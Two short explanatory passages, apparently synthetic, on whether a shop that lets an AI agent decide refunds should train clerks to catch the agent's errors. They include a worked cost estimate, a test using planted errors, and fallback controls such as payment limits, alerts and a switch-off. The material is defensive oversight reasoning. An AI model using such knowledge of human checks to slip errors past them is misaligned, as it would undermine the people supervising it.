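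The shop can avoid most of the extra mistakes by letting the agent's decision stand unless a second person agrees with the clerk. Clerks may take practice less seriously when their decision doesn't count, but aviation relies on simulators even though pilots have the same problem there. The remaining cost is wages, which the shop can compare with what practice saves in an outage. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests during a ten-day outage, and clerks get 8% wrong without practice and 4% with it. Practice then prevents 400 mistakes worth $16,000, so it pays for itself if such an outage happens at least once every 22 months or so. If outages are rarer, or if customers can wait ten days for a refund, the objection is right about this kind of practice.

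When a shop uses an AI agent to decide refunds, a clerk who is worse than the agent at deciding them can still be good at catching its errors. Practice at this can be worthwhile even if the agent has a good record, because that record is no help once the agent has gone wrong. But practice can help only if clerks are able to see the errors. The shop can check this by giving planted errors to clerks who have just finished a refresher. If even they miss most of them, more drills won't solve the problem, and the shop would do better to spend the money on payment limits, automatic alerts and a quick way to switch the agent off.
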